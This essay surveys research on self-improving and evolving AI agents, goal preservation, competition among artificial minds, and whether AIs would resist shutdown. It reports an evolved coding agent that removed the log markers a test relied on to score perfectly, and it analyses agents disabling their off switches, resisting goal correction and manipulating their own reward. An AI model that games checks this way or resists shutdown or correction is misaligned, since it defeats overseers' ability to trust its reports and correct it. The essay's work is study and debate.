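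After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in existing software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The agents had improved the code around the language model, while the model itself stayed the same. The new code let them, for example, edit files more precisely and choose the best of several attempts at a task. These improvements also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

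Zhang and colleagues tested whether self-modification mattered by running a version in which the original agent wrote all the changes. That version's scores rose at first and then levelled off. The archive also helped, because without it each agent could build only on the latest one, and a bad change held back everything that came later. The line leading to the best SWE-bench agent, which was produced with the archive, twice passed through agents that scored worse than their parents.

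Boudry called these agents domesticated because people chose the tests. Zhang and colleagues also chose the language model and the rule for picking parents, and the agents could not change any of the three. The process was also slow, with one run on SWE-bench taking about two weeks, or roughly four hours per new agent.

An agent that gets better at coding could also get better at improving itself, because changing its own code is a coding task. Getting better at most other tasks would not have this effect. Zhang and colleagues also warn that if a test leaves out some property people want, such as safety, repeated self-modification could make the problem worse over generations. They found no harmful behaviour in their coding agents. But Lo and Zhao describe a descendant that got a perfect score on a test for hallucinated tool use, in which an agent claims to have used a tool when it has not.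 The descendant had removed the log markers that the test relied on.

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent partly by its clade (the agent and its descendants). This measure is closer to biological fitness than a test score is, because it can credit an agent that does poorly itself but has successful offspring.

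*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) still described self-evolution without human intervention as an aspiration rather than the norm. Even an agent that can rewrite its own improvement procedure needs some standard for telling better versions from worse ones. As long as people set that standard, they are practicing artificial selection, as animal breeders do.

### Why an agent might keep its goals

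An agent that chose its own standard might use its power over its successors to prevent change. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any intelligent system would try to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's later versions still pursue it. By the same reasoning, an agent has a motive to stay in operation.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this argument holds. Their agents choose between possible futures by estimating

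$$V=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k u(h_k)$$

Here $h_k$ is everything that has happened by step $k$, $u$ measures how well that history satisfies the agent's goal, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later results count for less.

Whether an agent that can modify itself keeps its goal depends on how it judges the future. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent that finds a bug it can use to replace its goal with one that every situation satisfies perfectly. If the agent judges the future by the goals it will have then, it makes the change and stops caring about chess. If it judges by its present goal, it refuses, because its future self would win fewer games without that goal. An agent that doesn't foresee how a modification will affect its later choices is indifferent to the change, and may damage itself by accident.

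Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent makes only harmless changes to itself if it foresees their effects and judges them by its present goal. Such an agent can still make itself faster or better at chess. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier proof, but for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict improvement. Both results concern ideal agents that always choose the best available action.

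The drawback is that such an agent also resists correction. If its developers made a mistake in its goal, its reason for not changing the goal is also a reason to stop them from fixing it. A lineage of such agents would not drift towards selfishness, but any harmful goal it started with would last. This matters less for now because developers decide how to train the next version of a model, whatever goal the current one has.

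The philosophy paper *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the claim that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. It argues that being rational about means requires an agent to take the steps that serve its current goals. An agent that has dropped a goal is not failing to pursue any goal it still has, so there is no moment at which dropping the goal makes it irrational.

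A commenter in an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replies with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. The commenter thinks that if she decides not to press it, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing something that will prevent it. This seems right for an agent that cares about the wall, but not for one that cares only about never failing at whatever goal it currently has. The paper's author also accepts in the discussion that AIs might preserve their goals for other reasons.

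Evolution depends on what agents do rather than on what rationality requires. If even a few agents in a large population let their goals change, and their successors inherit the new goals, selection has variation to act on.

### Copying without errors

An agent that wants its successors to share its goals must also be able to copy itself accurately. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how much copying error a self-copying molecule can survive. If a sequence has $L$ letters and each has a probability $u$ of being miscopied, the share of copies without any error is

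$$(1-u)^L\approx e^{-uL}$$

If the original sequence produces $\sigma$ times as many copies as its mutants do, it survives only when $\sigma e^{-uL} > 1$, or equivalently when $uL < \ln\sigma$. Beyond this limit, called the error threshold, mutants replace the original faster than selection can restore it.

An RNA virus with a 10,000-letter genome that miscopies one letter in 10,000 would average one error per copy, so about 37% of its copies would be perfect. The original sequence would have to reproduce more than 2.7 times as fast as its mutants to persist.

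A 100-gigabyte model has 800 billion bits, 80 million times as many symbols as the virus. But if a computer miscopies only one bit in $10^{15}$, it makes an average of 0.0008 errors per copy, and more than 99.9% of copies are perfect. The computer can also compare the checksums of the original and the copy, short numbers that depend on every bit of the file, and copy the file again if they don't match. A random error escapes a 256-bit checksum with a probability of about $10^{-77}$. Out of a billion copies, about 800,000 would contain an error before the check, and almost certainly none would afterwards.

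Above Eigen's threshold, copying errors are too frequent for adaptations to survive. To stop evolving, a lineage must instead copy itself so accurately that no new variants appear. Software is already copied almost that accurately, which is one reason computer worms have hardly evolved.

Exact copying doesn't end selection among variants that already exist. If two lineages with different goals both copy themselves perfectly and one leaves 1% more copies in each generation, it will replace the other when resources are limited. After that, both terms of the Price equation for goals are zero, because the survivors all have the same goals and pass them on unchanged. Perfect copying therefore preserves the winner's goals, which may not be the goals that most agents had at the start.

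### How goals could change anyway

A checksum can detect accidental changes, but it doesn't help when an agent wants to change. An agent might retrain its model to become more capable, and retraining alters the weights. Everitt and colleagues treat the goal as a separate component that an agent can leave alone while it changes everything else. Nobody knows how to find such a component in a language model, where skills and any goals are mixed together in the weights. Retraining to improve the skills could therefore change the goals too.

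If each round of retraining had a 1% chance of changing an agent's goal, only about 37% of lineages would still have the original goal after 100 rounds. The calculation is the same as for the virus. But the agent could not detect a changed goal by comparing checksums, because retraining is meant to change the weights. It would have to judge its successor's goals by testing the successor's behaviour, and Müller and colleagues have pointed out that such tests easily miss rare failures.

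The Darwin Gödel Machine avoided this problem by changing only the code around the model. An agent could do the same to protect its goals, but the unchanged model would then limit how far it could improve, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. New code can also change what an agent does, even if the model stays the same.

Errors of judgement could be worse than errors of copying. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020), the agents can modify themselves but don't always choose the best action. Each choice can fall short of the best by up to $\varepsilon$, as the agent measures value. In the worst case, the loss after $t$ steps is

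$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The possible loss grows exponentially until nothing is left to lose. Suppose the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the agent's possible error $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, so the most it could gain from any point on is 10. Discounting shrinks a loss of 10 that lies 66 steps ahead to about a thousandth of its size, or about 0.01, which is within the agent's possible error. The agent could therefore accept a modification that, by its own original standard, ruins everything from step 67 onwards.

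Other imperfections are less dangerous. Tětek and colleagues find that the possible loss does not grow over time if the agent always chooses the action it judges best but is slightly wrong about what people value or how the world works. Such an agent sees no benefit in moving away from its current goal.

This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would do so badly. They also assume that an agent can modify itself in any way at any time and that nobody corrects it. But their result shows that Everitt and colleagues' proof doesn't apply to agents that are only close to perfect. Any real agent will sometimes choose badly, and its mistakes could produce successors with new goals even if it copies every bit correctly.

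### Rivals that accept change

Even a lineage that managed to keep its goals might lose to others that didn't. In Lo and Zhao's example, a lineage that kept its old behaviour after the environment changed would fall behind a well-adapted one by 8.4% per generation. After 50 generations, the well-adapted lineage would have grown about 58 times as much.

But an agent can keep its goal while changing its behaviour. An agent whose goal is to cure diseases will change its methods if better ones cure more people. The fixed goal puts it at a disadvantage only if the goal itself reduces the number of copies it leaves. Suppose that each generation of such agents spends 5% of its resources on medicine, while its rivals spend everything on making copies. If the number of copies is proportional to the resources spent on them, the ratio of medical agents to rivals falls by a factor of about 170 in 100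 generations.

The medical agents could put off their research and compete first, but they would cure nobody until the competition ended. If their rivals will not agree to stop competing, the agents could die out even if accurate copying keeps their goals the same.

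## Where would long competition among artificial minds lead, and could it be stopped?

Hendrycks worried about what competition might do to AIs in the fairly near future. Other writers have asked what would be left after thousands of generations of competition, perhaps spread across many star systems. Nobody can test this, so they argue from economics, evolutionary theory and a few historical episodes, and their conclusions are speculative.

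### Minds that only work

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sees no reason to rely on evolution to keep producing things worth having, even though it has produced animals that play and people who make music.

He imagines uploads, which are human minds reproduced on computers from detailed brain scans. An upload can copy itself as soon as it can pay for the hardware, without waiting decades for a new generation. In one of his scenarios, uploads become more competitive by buying standard modules that perform mental tasks better than they can. Eventually the economy consists of modules trading with other modules, and perhaps none of it is conscious. In another, the workers do nothing but work, because those that stopped to dance or tell jokes earned less and left fewer copies.

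Dancing and joking persisted among humans, so they may have benefited our ancestors. Bostrom suggests that they work partly as signals that are hard to fake, like a peacock's tail, because only someone healthy and quick-witted can do them well. But an upload could prove its abilities by letting a trusted auditor inspect its code, which would take far less time and effort than years of violin practice.

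Minds that valued play could agree to boycott those that did not, but each would gain by breaking the boycott. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could reliably prevent the outcome he fears. A singleton is a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own position. A democratic world government could be one and still allow many different ways of life. A singleton could ban the creation of certain kinds of mind, or use taxes to change which kinds do well.

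Suppose some minds spend 5% of their income on enjoying themselves, the same share that the agents who wanted to cure diseases spent on medicine. A 5% tax on minds that only work would remove their growth advantage, but only if almost all of them paid it. If workers who escape the tax make up 1% of the population and have room to expand, their numbers grow by about 5% per generation relative to everyone else's, and they become half the population after about 90 generations. An alliance covering most of the world would therefore only delay their spread, unless it also controlled the resources that outsiders need.

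### What copying does to wages

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a world in which emulated human brains, or ems, do nearly all the work. Investors keep copying ems as long as each new copy earns more than it costs to run, so the population grows until pay falls to the running cost.

For example, suppose a million copies each earn $100 a day and cost $10 a day in electricity and hardware. Anyone who runs another copy makes a profit of $90 a day, so the number of copies grows. As more of them compete for work, pay might fall by 20% each time their number doubles. After a little over ten doublings, about 1.3 billion copies would earn $10 a day each, and adding another would no longer be profitable. Together they would earn nearly 130 times as much as the original million did, but all of it would go to electricity and hardware. If the population doubled every month,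 this would take less than a year.

In Bostrom's scenario, a copy that now spends a tenth of its working day on music earns $9 and can't pay its $10 bill. This can happen even if nobody dislikes music.

If all but one in a thousand minds refused to be copied into poverty, the few who agreed could still fill the market after about ten more doublings. At one doubling a month, that would delay the fall in pay by about ten months. Falling birth rates in rich countries show that wealth doesn't automatically lead people to multiply, but they are weak evidence about copied minds. A small group that likes to multiply can become the majority, and would do so 300 times as fast with generations of a month as with generations of 25 years. A legal limit on copying would keep pay up if it applied everywhere copies could work.

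Hanson thinks ems could find such lives worth living, as many poor people have. His wage argument doesn't depend on whether he is right about that.

### A race across space

Hanson had earlier applied similar reasoning to space in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In the paper, each star belongs to whoever reaches it first. Colonists send a probe to a star, where it uses local material to build more probes and launches them at stars further out.

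Suppose one lineage of colonists takes 101 years for each step, while its rivals take 100, because it pauses to make life pleasant. After 10,000 steps it is 10,000 years behind, and its rivals are about 100 steps ahead. If they all travel the same route, the slower lineage finds every star taken. The colonists at the frontier would therefore descend from lineages that never paused.

They would probably be wasteful too. A colony at the frontier gains nothing by saving material for the colonies behind it. If a colony could make its next probes slightly faster by taking apart a whole planetary system, lineages that did so would reach the next stars first. The "commons" in Hanson's title are these resources, which nobody owns yet.

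### Futures that nobody chose

Something similar may already have happened to humanity. Farming feeds more people per area of land than hunting and gathering, so farming communities grew larger and tended to win fights with hunter-gatherers over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to leave, die or take up farming. Early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, yet after thousands of years nearly everyone farmed.

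In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi uses this case to explain an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Under this definition, such a future could be good or bad. The definition excludes competition that someone set up for a purpose, such as elections, and compromises that leave everybody partly dissatisfied.

Much of the modern world seems to have been shaped by people's choices rather than by selection. For instance, many countries have survived despite restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which probably makes them less competitive. Assadi gives two reasons not to assume that this will continue. First, people are now much richer than they need to be to stay alive, but population growth could eventually use up the surplus if a given stock of resources can yield only so much wealth. Second,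 technology has changed so quickly that the best institutions for one period have not had time to displace the others before the next period began. If technology stopped changing, the best institutions could have enough time to do so.

Assadi identifies three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. The most obvious is a world government, which could ban practices that nobody wants but that give an advantage. States might form one by agreement, or one state might conquer the rest. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and a similar acceleration could take a country that starts at 15% most of the way to 100%. The government would also have to last, and even a million years is only about a thousandth of the time the Earth should remain habitable.

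Another possibility is strong coordination without a government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the fishing area into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved to the next spot every day, and the fishers policed the system themselves. Rival states find this harder, because each has to worry that the other will break the agreement. Suppose two countries agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war, and settle by giving it 60% of the disputed land. The land makes that country stronger, and nothing stops it from then demanding more.

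Better technology could make promises easier to check or enforce, but it could also help cheaters. In a 2015 contest, programmers tried to write software for an imaginary nuclear inspection so that it would look honest to experts but accept fake warheads. The winning program accepted objects containing very little fissile material.

The remaining condition is a strong advantage for defenders, which would let a group ignore its competitors. Before ships could reach the Andaman Islands, the islanders could keep hunting and gathering no matter what farmers did elsewhere. The expansion of the universe will also cut groups of galaxies off from one another, but only after tens of billions of years.

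If an evolutionary future is certain without any of these conditions, its probability is at least

$$P(\text{no government})\times P(\text{no coordination})\times P(\text{no defensive advantage})$$

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. With 60%, 70% and 50%, for example, the product is 21%. Allowing for a 10% chance that humanity dies out or loses power to AI first, it is about 19%. Assadi doesn't argue for particular figures. The formula is more useful for showing how much confidence it takes to dismiss the problem, since three equal factors have to be about 21% or lower before their product falls below 1%.

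### Competing now and spending later

The formula depends on the assumption that unrestrained competition must produce an evolutionary future. But competition changes what a population wants only if some goals lead to more copies than others. Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that goals need not differ in this way, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano developed the argument in 2013.

Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start colonising space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with happy people, while the Locusts only want to expand. If the Eudaimonians stopped at every star to build somewhere pleasant, they would lose. Instead, they can behave like the Locusts until nobody can expand any further, and only then use what they hold to make people happy.

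To do this, their probes need only an extra instruction. Each probe already carries a vast store of data, which weighs far less than its fuel, machinery and shielding. Shulman suggested that the instruction might slow a probe by as little as one part in a trillion. After 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, or less than four days' travel at close to the speed of light. If they had expanded 1% more slowly to enjoy the journey, they would be 100 million light years behind.

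Christiano's version doesn't depend on space travel. An agent that wants happy people and one that wants copies of itself both need to survive and gather resources first, as the instrumental convergence thesis holds, so they should behave alike while they compete. If they do, the covariance between goals and number of copies in the Price equation is zero, and selection doesn't change the mix of goals.

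According to Christiano, this hasn't happened in biology because animals follow drives and habits instead of planning backwards from a distant result. Humans plan further ahead, but they can't make their children share their values. Minds that could pass on their goals accurately would not have that problem.

Selection would still favour patience. Christiano expects people who care today about what happens in a thousand years to have the most influence then, and he thinks this will make the future more altruistic. His argument supports the first claim better than the second, because a fanatic can be as patient as a philanthropist. Selection for patience would favour both over people who care only about the present, and which of the two prevailed would depend on how much each started with.

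Waiting can be worthwhile even without rivals. Suppose unspent resources grow by 10% a generation. An agent that starts with one unit and saves everything has about 13,800 units after 100 generations. If it instead spends 5% at the start of each generation, it spends about 90 units along the way and ends with about 82. The saver can use about 80 times as much in total, but only at the end.

### When waiting fails

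At that growth rate, saving makes sense only for an agent that values a benefit in the next generation at more than about 91% of the same benefit now. Hanson accepted that colonists could use Shulman's strategy if they first competed as hard as everyone else, but thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that self-control may be easier to program into a probe than to find in a human.

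The instruction to stop also has to survive copying. A lineage that lost it would suffer no disadvantage during the race, because it would behave like all the others. Selection would not remove the mistake, so the colonists would depend entirely on checking their copies for errors.

Saving resources is useful only if their owner can keep them. Suppose the Eudaimonians have finished expanding and a Locust neighbour with equal resources devotes everything to attacking them. If an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to win, the Eudaimonians can hold out by using a third of their resources for defence and enjoy the other two thirds. If attack and defence are evenly matched, they have to use everything for defence and have nothing left to enjoy. This is why Assadi discusses the strategy under defensive advantage.

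The race must also end. Because the universe is expanding, colonists can reach only galaxies within a few billion light years. As these fill up, colonists gain less and less from being faster, whereas in an endless universe even a handicap of one in a trillion would eventually be decisive.

Competition in Hanson's labour market has no such finish. A copy that gave up music to enjoy it later would face the same bills and rivals next year. It couldn't save either, because its pay only covers its running costs. Shulman's argument is therefore much stronger for a race to claim a fixed stock of resources than for an economy in which competition never stops.

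An agent can't put off acting on some values until the competition ends, because they concern how the competition is run. If the most efficient way to expand uses workers that suffer, an agent that wants to prevent suffering can't expand that way without causing it. Happiness at the end might outweigh the suffering, but the competition could last billions of years. An agent that values consciousness has less of a problem if it can hand its affairs to an unconscious program, though it would then depend on that program to restart it later.

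In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk he gave in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that values such as beauty or the prevention of suffering might lose to "locust-like" ones even if people knew how to give AIs the goals they intend. He considered this a deeper threat than the waste that conflict causes. Two sides might agree to avoid a wasteful war, but an agreement would not help good values much if their holders were already too weak to bargain.

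Christiano himself later listed ways the argument could fail. It may be easier to build AIs that pursue easily checked goals, such as making money, than AIs that pursue a good life for people. Groups may also cooperate more easily around simple goals. And an agent that cares only about expansion is harder to blackmail by threatening people than one that cares about them.

Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require restraining competition a good deal, at least from locust-like systems, despite the risks of doing so. Assadi is more cautious about a world government, which might become a tyranny and, with no foreign rivals to fall behind, could stagnate for a very long time. Assadi also points out that the people most worried about competition have the least reason to expect to stop it, because if competitive pressure shapes history more than decisions do, a decision to end that pressure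 may not achieve much either.

### How biology suppressed competition

Competition among living things has sometimes decreased without any government. Genes joined into chromosomes, one microbe came to live inside another, forming the complex cell, single cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies. Biologists call these changes major transitions. After each one, units that had once reproduced independently reproduced mainly as parts of a larger whole.

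The larger wholes reduce competition among their parts in several ways. An animal's body usually grows from a single fertilised egg, so its cells start out genetically almost identical, and selection has few differences to act on. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, descend from free-living bacteria. In most animals only the mother passes them on, which prevents two parents' mitochondria from competing inside the same offspring. Honeybee workers can lay eggs, but other workers eat most of them, so a worker gains little by laying eggs.

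Artificial minds could use some of the same methods. In 2010 Shulman suggested that copies of a single emulated mind might form a "superorganism". The copies would share goals, so one might accept its own deletion if that helped the rest. The group could also regularly replace its members with fresh copies of a version it had checked, much as an animal starts each new body from one cell. Such an organisation might have very little internal competition.

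An organisation that suppressed competition among its members would still compete with other organisations, just as animals suppress rivalry among their cells but fight each other over food. No state has ever ruled all of humanity, though Assadi notes that the largest units have tended to grow over time, in both the history of life and human history, which might suggest that a world government is the next step. A singleton would require this trend to continue until only one power remained, and so far it has always left several rivals at the top.

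### Could people and AI become one unit?

Paul Rainey, an evolutionary biologist, thinks the next major evolutionary transition could join humans to AI. He argues in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* that outside circumstances could make the partners reproduce together, even if they did not start out as a single unit, and that selection could then adapt them to each other. He calls this ecological scaffolding.

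In one of his examples, bacteria in a pond need oxygen from the surface and can stay at the surface only by clinging to reeds. A single cell settles on each reed and grows into a mat. When a mat collapses, cells from another mat colonise the empty reed. Mats therefore have offspring that resemble them, although no cell evolved to make this happen. The spacing of the reeds keeps the mats separate. Over time, selection can favour cells that grow more slowly but make a longer-lasting mat.

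Rainey's colleagues tested the idea with two types of a bacterium that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. They put equal numbers of both into 60 small wells, where the mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours they chose 30 of the communities and started two new ones from each, using samples of about 100 cells. When they chose communities at random, the green cells took over every well within 35 rounds, because they grew slightly faster. Both types survived when they chose the yellowest communities, because selection among communities overcame the green cells' advantage within them.

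For people and AI, the scaffold would be a society that required everyone to carry an AI device. A parent's device would pass its algorithms to the child's device, so children would inherit both their parents' genes and their parents' AI, including the ways the two affected each other's success. If some combinations of genes and AI left more descendants than others, selection would act on the combination. Rainey expects that people and AI would become more dependent on each other until the requirement was no longer necessary. He thinks such a transition could begin soon, even without anyone intending it, and worries that someone could manipulate it for malicious ends.

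Today's devices don't meet his conditions. Most AI assistants come from a few companies, which update them for millions of customers at once, so a child's assistant resembles a stranger's about as much as it resembles a parent's. Saved notes and personal settings would be easier to inherit than a model. Even with inheritance, selection would favour the combinations of person and AI that left more children, even if the AI was dishonest or its owner unhappy.

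The partners also reproduce at very different speeds. Rainey's colleagues selected among communities every two days, often enough to hold back the green cells. Software that people copied once a day would go through more than 9,000 generations in one human generation. Competition among the devices could undo the partnership long before selection on families had much effect, unless the rules also stopped devices from changing or spreading on their own.

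## Might artificial minds switch themselves off?

Forecasts of a long competition among artificial minds depend on those minds trying to keep running. Writers who doubt that they would try make three claims that are easy to confuse. One is that an AI would be indifferent to its survival and do nothing to prolong or shorten its operation. Another is that an AI would let the people responsible for it shut it down. The boldest is that an AI would choose to switch itself off.

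Evidence for one claim may not be evidence for the others. A soldier can badly want to live and still obey an order that will probably kill him. An AI that didn't care whether it ran could still accidentally disable its off switch, perhaps by deleting an unfamiliar program to free up memory. And an AI that planned to end itself might resist an earlier shutdown because it had work to finish first.

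### The argument from evolution

AIs might be indifferent to their own survival. Humans wish to live because that wish helped our ancestors survive long enough to breed, and AIs have no such ancestors. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued in 2019 that intelligence and the survival instinct are separate, though they evolved together in animals, and that engineers can build one without the other.

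Boudry develops the argument in an essay for Human Progress. He points out that natural selection doesn't always favour survival. A honeybee can die from using its sting, and a female praying mantis may eat the male after mating. He contrasts animals with a chess program, which picks the moves most likely to win but doesn't resist when someone switches it off just before checkmate.

The essay also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who says that "no law of complex systems" turns intelligent agents into ruthless conquerors. He offers women as a counterexample. Boudry concedes in a footnote that women still have a strong instinct for self-preservation. The example therefore supports the view that intelligence doesn't require a desire to dominate, but it doesn't show that intelligence can exist without a desire to live.

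Boudry thinks the word "goal" causes much of the confusion. He distinguishes an animal's goals, which are lasting drives tied to a sense of self, from a program's, which are narrow targets that apply only in certain contexts. He cites the AI scholar Jerry Kaplan, who expects that even a superintelligent AI would just wait for input. A reader replied that agents already pursue goals for about an hour at a time, that this period keeps doubling, and that agents with lasting goals will probably follow soon.

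An AI could also protect itself without fearing death. In *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?*, Fisher gives the example of his robot vacuum cleaner, which returns to its charging station when its battery runs low. He adds that an AI with a good backup would have little reason to fear being turned off if it trusted people to turn it on again. But even a fearless AI might conclude that it had a right to exist and defend itself for that reason.

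The argument from evolution and Drexler's observation that training doesn't reward a model for surviving each rule out one cause of a wish to live, but there may be others. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, cites an experiment in which agents that sought novelty learned to avoid dying in video games, though they had no evolved fear of death. Dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen so often that it was no longer new to them.

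### You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, which Omohundro and Bostrom defended, an AI has another reason to keep operating. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. It will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so it has a reason to disable its off switch. Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off, and it would otherwise certainly succeed. Disabling the switch raises its chance of success from 95% to 100%. If it cares only about the coffee, it should disable the switch unless doing so carries more than a 5% risk of failure.

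*Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, applies the same reasoning to a superintelligence with no survival instinct. It would still want to survive, because its goals would probably go unachieved otherwise. The argument from evolution doesn't rebut this, because the wish to survive comes from the agent's goals, not its ancestry.

Boudry answers that developers can give AIs conditional goals, such as a goal to pursue only while running and always subject to further instructions. This would work for an agent that chooses actions only for their immediate results. It is less clear that it would work for an agent that adds up everything it achieves while running, because it could achieve more by running longer.

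He also suggests a rule that any resistance to shutdown will set the AI's reward to zero. But an agent that values only future reward already expects zero after a shutdown, so it would lose nothing from the penalty. If there were even a small chance that its resistance would go unnoticed, resisting would have the higher expected reward. To deter resistance, the penalty would have to push the reward below zero or take away something the agent would keep by complying.

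### How strong is the reason to survive?

Thorstad points out in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that Bostrom's thesis combines two claims. The first is that certain things, such as survival and resources, would help an agent achieve almost any goal. The second is that intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Gallow explains in *Instrumental Divergence* why the second does not follow from the first. A billion dollars would help him with many of his aims, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail.

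Gallow tests the second claim by imagining an AI whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Each possible future gets a number for how much the AI wants it, and the AI chooses the action with the highest expected value. In a single choice between surviving and not surviving, every set of desires that favours surviving has a counterpart, with the sign of every number reversed, that favours not surviving by the same amount. If both sets are equally likely, the AI is as likely to choose one option as the other.

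Gallow finds that an AI with random desires would tend to leave less to chance, to preserve its present desires, and to prefer actions that give it more choices later. The last tendency can favour survival. Suppose that switching off leads to one outcome, while continuing lets the AI choose among three others. If each of the four is equally likely to be its favourite, it will continue three times out of four. Gallow warns that keeping options open is not the same as staying alive, though in some decisions the same choice does both.

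He accepts the random draw for the sake of argument but doubts that training would produce anything like it, which limits what his result implies about real systems. Developers build agents to finish tasks, and an agent usually has to keep running to finish one. Such agents may have a reason to survive far more often than an average over all possible desires would suggest. But a task with a natural end gives them no reason to survive once it is done.

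### When stopping is worth more than continuing

Everitt and colleagues' self-modifying agents judged each possible future by a discounted sum, in which later results count for less. If the results are numerical rewards, the same sum gives the value of staying alive. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) asked how an agent that maximises this sum would treat its own death. They define death as the point at which the agent permanently stops perceiving and acting. They prove that, for such an agent, death is equivalent to entering a state in which it receives zero reward forever.

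The agent's choice to avoid death therefore depends on whether its rewards are above or below zero. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent receives 0.5 at every step. Continuing is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9), or +5, which is above zero, so the agent avoids death. If its designer subtracts 1 from every reward, continuing is worth −5 and the agent ends itself at the first opportunity.

| Future | Value with the original rewards | Value after subtracting 1 from each reward |
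|---|---|---|
| Endless life at 0.8 per step | +8 | −2 |
| Endless life at 0.5 per step | +5 | −5 |
| Immediate death | 0 | 0 |

The subtraction lowers the value of every endless life by 10, so the agent still ranks endless lives in the same order. But death contains no rewards to subtract from, so its value stays the same and it moves from the bottom of the table to the top. An engineer who knew only how the agent ranks endless lives might think the change was harmless.

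Designers can avoid this by representing death explicitly as a state with its own reward. Subtracting 1 from that reward too would make death worth −10, so it would remain the worst outcome. Martin and colleagues' result shows how easily a choice of scale can determine whether an agent protects itself, but not that intelligent agents tend towards either behaviour.

An agent that has to learn about its surroundings may also misjudge the danger. Martin and colleagues studied AIXI, an idealised learner that no real machine has enough computing power to run. The longer AIXI survives, the more confident it becomes that its surroundings are safe, even if they are not, because it can never observe its own death. For example, suppose an agent starts out thinking it equally likely that every step carries a 10% risk of death and that no step carries any risk. After surviving 20 steps, it would think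 the dangerous case only about 11% likely. The same kind of observation selection effect complicates estimates of how often intelligence evolves.

The bias applies only to risks that the agent takes. If it never jumps off a certain cliff, it doesn't learn whether the fall would kill it, and it can go on believing that the fall would be fatal. In Martin and colleagues' analysis, such an agent comes to expect to live forever without necessarily thinking that it is immortal.

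These results describe agents that maximise future reward. Developers may use rewards to train a language model, but it usually receives none after training. Its behaviour then depends on the weights that training produced, so a model trained with negative rewards won't necessarily try to escape them later.

### Accepting shutdown

If breeders can keep AIs tame, as Boudry and Friederich argue, AIs should also accept shutdown, because developers want them to and can test for resistance before release. But it is difficult to make an ambitious agent accept shutdown. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) requires that an agent shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. He proves that agents meeting some apparently harmless conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when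 doing so leaves them somewhat worse off.

In the reward example, the agent has an incentive to prevent the button press at +0.5 per step and to cause it at −0.5. It is indifferent only if continuing is worth exactly zero. That balance is hard to maintain because a useful agent's prospects change all the time, and even a slight move away from zero gives it a preference.

### Choosing one's own reward

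A mind that could set its own reward might have no further reason to do its task. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model this with a "delusion box", any device that lets an agent alter its inputs before it receives them. An agent that works for rewards can use the box to give itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

Suppose the agent puts the probability that the box exists at $P$, and expects an average reward of $\bar r$ if it ignores a real box. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Ignoring it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, which assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

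$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work would switch once it was more than about 67% sure of the box. It might need to be surer if it expected a higher reward from honest work.

Ring and Orseau find that two other kinds of agent would also use the box. One seeks a particular goal, and can show itself observations in which the goal has been reached. Another tries to predict its inputs, and can feed itself a sequence that is trivial to predict. An agent that seeks knowledge would mostly avoid the box, because it can learn nothing from inputs it wrote itself.

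An agent that deceives itself can give up its task without shutting down. If it receives a reward at every step, halting would end those rewards, so it has to keep running to collect them. The goal-seeking agent is a better candidate for switching itself off, since it can reach its goal only once. After that, no action can raise or lower its total, so it would have no reason to prefer continuing over ending, or the reverse.

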